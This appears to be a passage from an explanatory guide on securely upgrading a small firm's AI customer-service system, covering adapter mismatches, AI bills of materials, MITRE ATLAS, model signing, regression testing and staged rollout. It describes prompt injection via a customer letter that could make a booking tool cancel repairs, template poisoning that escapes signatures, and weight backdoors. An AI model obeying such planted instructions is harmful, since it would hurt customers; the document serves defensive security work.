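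If the engineer installs the new server, tool and model together and the service then gives out a stranger's address, she won't know which change to undo. Each part can be old or new, which makes eight combinations, or six without the two that put the new model on the old server. She can test only three if she replaces the server first, then the tool, then the model, because each combination then differs from the last by one part. The server goes first because of the repair.

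She works with the operations manager, who knows what a mistake would cost the business, and a colleague who had no say in choosing the new parts. They agree in advance on what would stop the upgrade.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces | What stops the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Engineer | A list of parts, versions, hashes and matching parts | A part of unknown origin, or one that doesn't match |
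| Threat model | Engineer and manager | A revised list of possible attacks and limits | A new ability that nobody can limit |
| Isolated loading | Engineer | Checked files and a log of what happened on loading | A bad signature, or an attempt to run code or connect out |
| Regression tests | Engineer and colleague | Old and new results side by side | A forbidden action, or more successful attacks than agreed |
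| Limited release | Manager | Results from a few customers | A forbidden action |
| Monitoring | Engineer, with the manager as backup | Records and alerts | An alert that nobody can explain |
| Rollback | Engineer or manager | The old service, running again | A failed rehearsal before release |

### Parts that have to match

The lock file already lists the ordinary packages. The engineer adds the parts that no package manager tracks, and what each of them needs:

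| Part | Version | Has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1.1 | The new inference server |
| Adapter | Trained in March | Language model 1.0 |
| Index of the manuals | Built in May | The embedding model that built it |
| Order tool | 2.0 | Its own database account |

The adapter stops the upgrade. It comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights alone and stores the changes in a small separate file. For each table of weights *W*, the adapter has two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the server calculates with

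*W* + *sBA*

where *s* is a fixed scaling number. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* and *A*, at a width of 16, contain 131,072 between them.

The changes make sense only when the server adds them to the weights they were calculated for. But if versions 1.0 and 1.1 have tables of the same size, the server can add the changes to either version without giving the engineer an error message.

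Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured how such a mismatch can affect accuracy. They combined public adapters with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the result on school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 21.7 percentage points when the set included an adapter trained for Llama 3 instead of 3.1, and by 9.2 points without the unsuitable adapters. They didn't test whether the wrong adapter also made the model easier to attack, though it might.

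They also checked 80 random public adapters for an exact match with the base model and for changes large enough to have any effect. Only six passed. This failure rate overstates how many are defective, because some of the adapters that failed work properly on the model they were trained for, but it does suggest that an engineer can easily pick up a mismatched one. *LoRA-X* (2025) proposes a way to move adapters to a related base model without new training, and shows it working for image models. The heat pump firm's engineer retrains her adapter on version 1.1, which takes a day.

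### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory that extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to models and datasets. Two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). Both have added fields for AI. The entry for the firm's new model might give its name, version, licence and download address, the datasets behind it, and its known limitations.

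Few organisations produce these files. *AIBoMGen* (2026) blames low awareness, immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping the files up to date.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) scores AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The researchers generated the AIBOMs themselves, using an OWASP tool that fills in whatever it can find on a model's page. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholders. About 39 percent of the files listed datasets, and 10 percent had a safety-risk assessment.

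The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Seven fields from the model documentation were empty in every file, including intended use, which is a standard heading in such documentation. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts data could affect which fields appear. They scored no field for an adapter's exact base model, so an AIBOM could score well and still omit the detail that stopped this upgrade.

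An AIBOM also can't reveal a backdoor or a false entry. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to help write SPDX files. This would save work, but the model could invent a dataset name and the file would still look complete. The tool's developers have yet to try it on real pipelines.

### New abilities and known attacks

The old tool could only read orders, but an instruction hidden in a customer's letter could make the new one cancel a repair in January. The manager points out that this could leave a family without heating, so they limit the tool to the logged-in customer's visits and have it send a confirmation to the address on the order. They would have kept the booking function off if the supplier had offered no way to set such limits.

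To find attacks she hasn't thought of, the engineer goes through MITRE ATLAS, a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. It groups attackers' methods, called techniques, by the attackers' goals, called tactics, and includes case studies and suggested mitigations. An attack on the booking tool might start with initial access (the customer sends the letter), continue with execution (the model requests the tool) and end with impact (the visit disappears). She can then ask which of these steps the firm would notice.

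The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. By May 2026 there were about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and has added a way to filter techniques by maturity (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A firm of fifteen people can use the filter to set aside techniques that have worked only in research.

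Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help, among them Microsoft, Siemens and JPMorganChase. That is reasonable evidence that large companies find the catalogue useful, but nobody has shown that companies using it suffer fewer successful attacks. MITRE also uses the catalogue to study incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent to find the techniques that attackers depend on, since blocking one could stop several attacks.

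ATLAS can't detect anything in the firm's own service, and it has gaps. In June 2025, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed five kinds of attack missing from it, including prompt stealing and hostile fine-tuning. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on already documented attacks and for not prescribing controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework, but its first criticism is fair. The second seems weaker, since EC-Council, which trains security staff, counts 35 mitigations in ATLAS.

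### Security information from the model's maker

The engineer also wants to know how the developer protected and tested version 1.1. Engineers usually look for this in the model card, a document that publishers release with a model to describe its purpose, data and performance. Datasets have a similar document called a datasheet, but neither document has a standard section on security.

In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) proposes adding a security section to model cards. It would cover the risks of attack, the sources and cleaning of the data, protections in the model, limits on queries, and the results of security tests. Datasheets would get extra questions, such as whether anyone has successfully attacked the dataset and whether it will have security updates. For the heat pump firm's own model, the security section might record that the engineer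 removed addresses from the training emails, that each customer may ask 30 questions an hour, and how many planted instructions the model followed in its last test.

This is still a proposal, and publishers often leave existing cards empty. Appel cites a study in which fewer than half the models had a card. Attackers can also read the security section, and publishers may fill it in wrongly or forget to update it. Appel suggests an experiment that would attack systems built with and without the new documentation and compare the results. Until someone runs it, the main argument for the proposal is that developers who have to write about security may think about it more.

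### Checking the files before opening them

The engineer copies the new model to a machine with no passwords, no customer data and no outgoing connection. She checks the model's signature before loading it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature as a separate file that lists the model's files with a hash for each, and includes a digital signature over the whole list. Changing one character in the model's configuration file makes the check fail. With keyless signing, the engineer gives the checking program the identity of the publisher she expects, and the program rejects even a valid signature from anyone else.

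The list has to include templates, the files that arrange a model's input. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that hides in them. Many publishers sign only the weights, so an attacker can alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs would prevent the attack.

Some publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF describes an experiment with the model hub Kaggle. Checking signatures is less common. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that people who run inference servers still have to set up the check themselves. The engineer therefore adds it to her release script.

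A developer's signature is little help if the firm runs a copy that someone else has compressed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the exact file from the full-size weights, partly because their file format, GGUF, has no field for the software environment that produced the file. But when Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they recreated seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors.

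A signature from whoever compressed the model wouldn't prove that they had started from the developer's weights or that they hadn't added a backdoor. The engineer therefore downloads the signed original, compresses it herself and runs all later tests on the compressed copy.

Then she loads the model, and stops if it needs permission to run its own code or if the machine's log shows an attempt to open a connection. A backdoor in the weights would cause neither, so she can't tell from a clean log how the model will answer.

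### Repeating the old attacks

A security regression test takes attacks already tried on the old version of a system and repeats them on the new one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompts or the search method changes, or the documents change substantially. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones as long as they break no rules. The engineer also runs the set after changing the server or a tool.

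Users can't assume that a newer model is safer. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites research in which updates to the GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently make them harder to attack. Providers seldom announce what has got worse, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), so each user has to decide how much change is acceptable.

A model's average score can improve after an update even though the new version fails tests the old one passed. Suppose the test set has 200 planted instructions. The old model ignores 188 of them and the new one ignores 190, but seven of the ten that the new model follows are ones the old model ignored. The engineer reads those seven failures and finds that each instruction was inside a table, so she knows to look next at how the new model handles tables. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026)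 found the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks, where updated models scored higher on average but failed some questions that earlier versions had answered correctly. No single measurement predicted which questions those would be.

The tool's limits are ordinary code, so she tests them without the model. She sends the tool a request to move another customer's visit and expects a refusal every time. One failure stops the upgrade. For the model, she can only measure how often an attack succeeds, and she has to repeat each attack because the answers vary. An attack that works 3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of failing in all of 100 tries.

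A fixed set also covers only old attacks, and defences that stop old attacks often fail against new ones designed to get around them. Her colleague therefore spends an afternoon trying to fool the new version, and she adds any successful attacks to the set. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists safety regression testing as an open problem, so she has no agreed standard for how many cases are enough.

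### A small release and a way back

The manager now gives the new version to 5 percent of customers. If the service has 400 chats a day, about 20 of them will use the new version. A fault that affects one chat in 20 would probably appear within two or three days, since 45 chats give a 90 percent chance of at least one case. A fault that affects one chat in 500 would need about 1,150 chats for the same chance, or 57 days. A small firm can't wait that long for each upgrade, so its limited release will catch only common faults. There may also be no attacker among the chosen customers.

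A limited release limits the damage only if the new version's access is also limited. If the new tool's database account can open every order, one chat in which the tool is misled could expose them all. The engineer gives the trial version an account that can open only the orders of customers in the trial.

The server records the versions of the model, adapter, server and tool with every answer. The engineer gets an alert if the tool refuses an unusual number of requests, which may mean somebody is trying to misuse it. She also has the service answer a few fixed test questions every hour. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends such questions, known as canary tests, for noticing when a hosted model has changed without warning. Her model is on the firm's own disk, but the order tool runs on its supplier's computers and could also change without warning. The records contain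 customers' messages, so she restricts who can open them and deletes them after a month.

She rehearses the rollback before the first customer gets the new version. It restores the old model with its old adapter but leaves the new server in place, because the old server has the security flaw. She knows the old model runs on the new server because she tested that combination first. The old order tool will be gone at the end of the month, so after that her only fallback is to turn off bookings. Rollback also can't recall an email or restore a cancelled visit, so the tool has to log every change to a visit so that the manager can rebook the visits and phone the customers.

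### Measured effects and expert judgement

Only some of these steps have measured effects. Tests support checks in ordinary code and safer model loading, and the dates of the two attacks on LiteLLM support a three-day installation delay. The adapter experiment measured how a mismatch affected maths, so it is weaker evidence for security. A signature check will reliably detect a changed file if the private key is safe, but nobody knows how many real attacks it would prevent.

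The case for threat modelling with ATLAS, security sections in model cards, limited release and rehearsed rollback rests mainly on judgement. Researchers have measured how complete AIBOMs are but have not tested whether firms that use them are safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends ten practices, including inventories, signatures, canary prompts and recovery drills, but gives no measurements of their effects.

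We can judge without an experiment that a firm can't go back to an old model it has deleted. But judgement is a poor guide to how an engineer with two spare days should divide them among these practices. She should probably start with the tool's limits and isolated loading, which protect the firm even when the model behaves badly, and complete the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) later.

### Safe defaults and who pays for them

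The upgrade took most of the engineer's week, and thousands of other firms may be doing the same work on the same software. Library makers could do part of that work once for everybody.

Suppose 10,000 firms use a server whose password check is off by default. If each firm spends two hours finding and turning on the setting, they spend 20,000 hours in total, and any firm that never hears of the setting stays exposed. If the maintainers instead spend 200 hours turning the check on by default, and the change breaks 5 percent of installations, with each firm affected losing an eight-hour working day, the total is 4,200 hours. With these invented figures, the safe default takes less time overall unless it breaks about a quarter or more of all installations. The difficulty is that the maintainers have to do extra work to save users time.

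Model hubs could take on some of the work too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented scanning of uploads. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub relied on safer file formats, and PyTorch Hub left security entirely to the user. Scanning a file once at the hub takes less effort than having every downloader scan it, although scanners miss things and a "Safe" label may make people careless.

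Software should by default require a password, refuse to run code from a model file and check signatures, because these protections are useful to nearly everyone. Users who need an exception should be able to make one. Users also have to set the limits that are specific to their own work, since no maintainer can know, for example, that a repair visit should be rescheduled only at the request of the customer who booked it.

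Somebody has to pay for that work. Two full-time security engineers at $200,000 each would cost each of the 10,000 firms $40 a year, less than most would spend on an hour of a consultant's time. But a firm that pays nothing gets the same free software, so few have a reason to contribute. Paid early access to security fixes would give them a reason, but it would leave everyone else exposed for longer. Foundations avoid that problem by funding work that all users get at the same time, as OSTIF did with the ExecuTorch audit, but they usually pay for projects with an end date rather than ongoing maintenance.

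It would probably be fairest for the companies that earn most from a library to fund its upkeep through a foundation, since they have the most to lose from a flaw and can spare the money. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may encourage this, because manufacturers that are responsible for their products have a reason to help volunteers keep maintaining the components. Money alone won't be enough, because LiteLLM had a company behind it and still left a published key active for 136 days.
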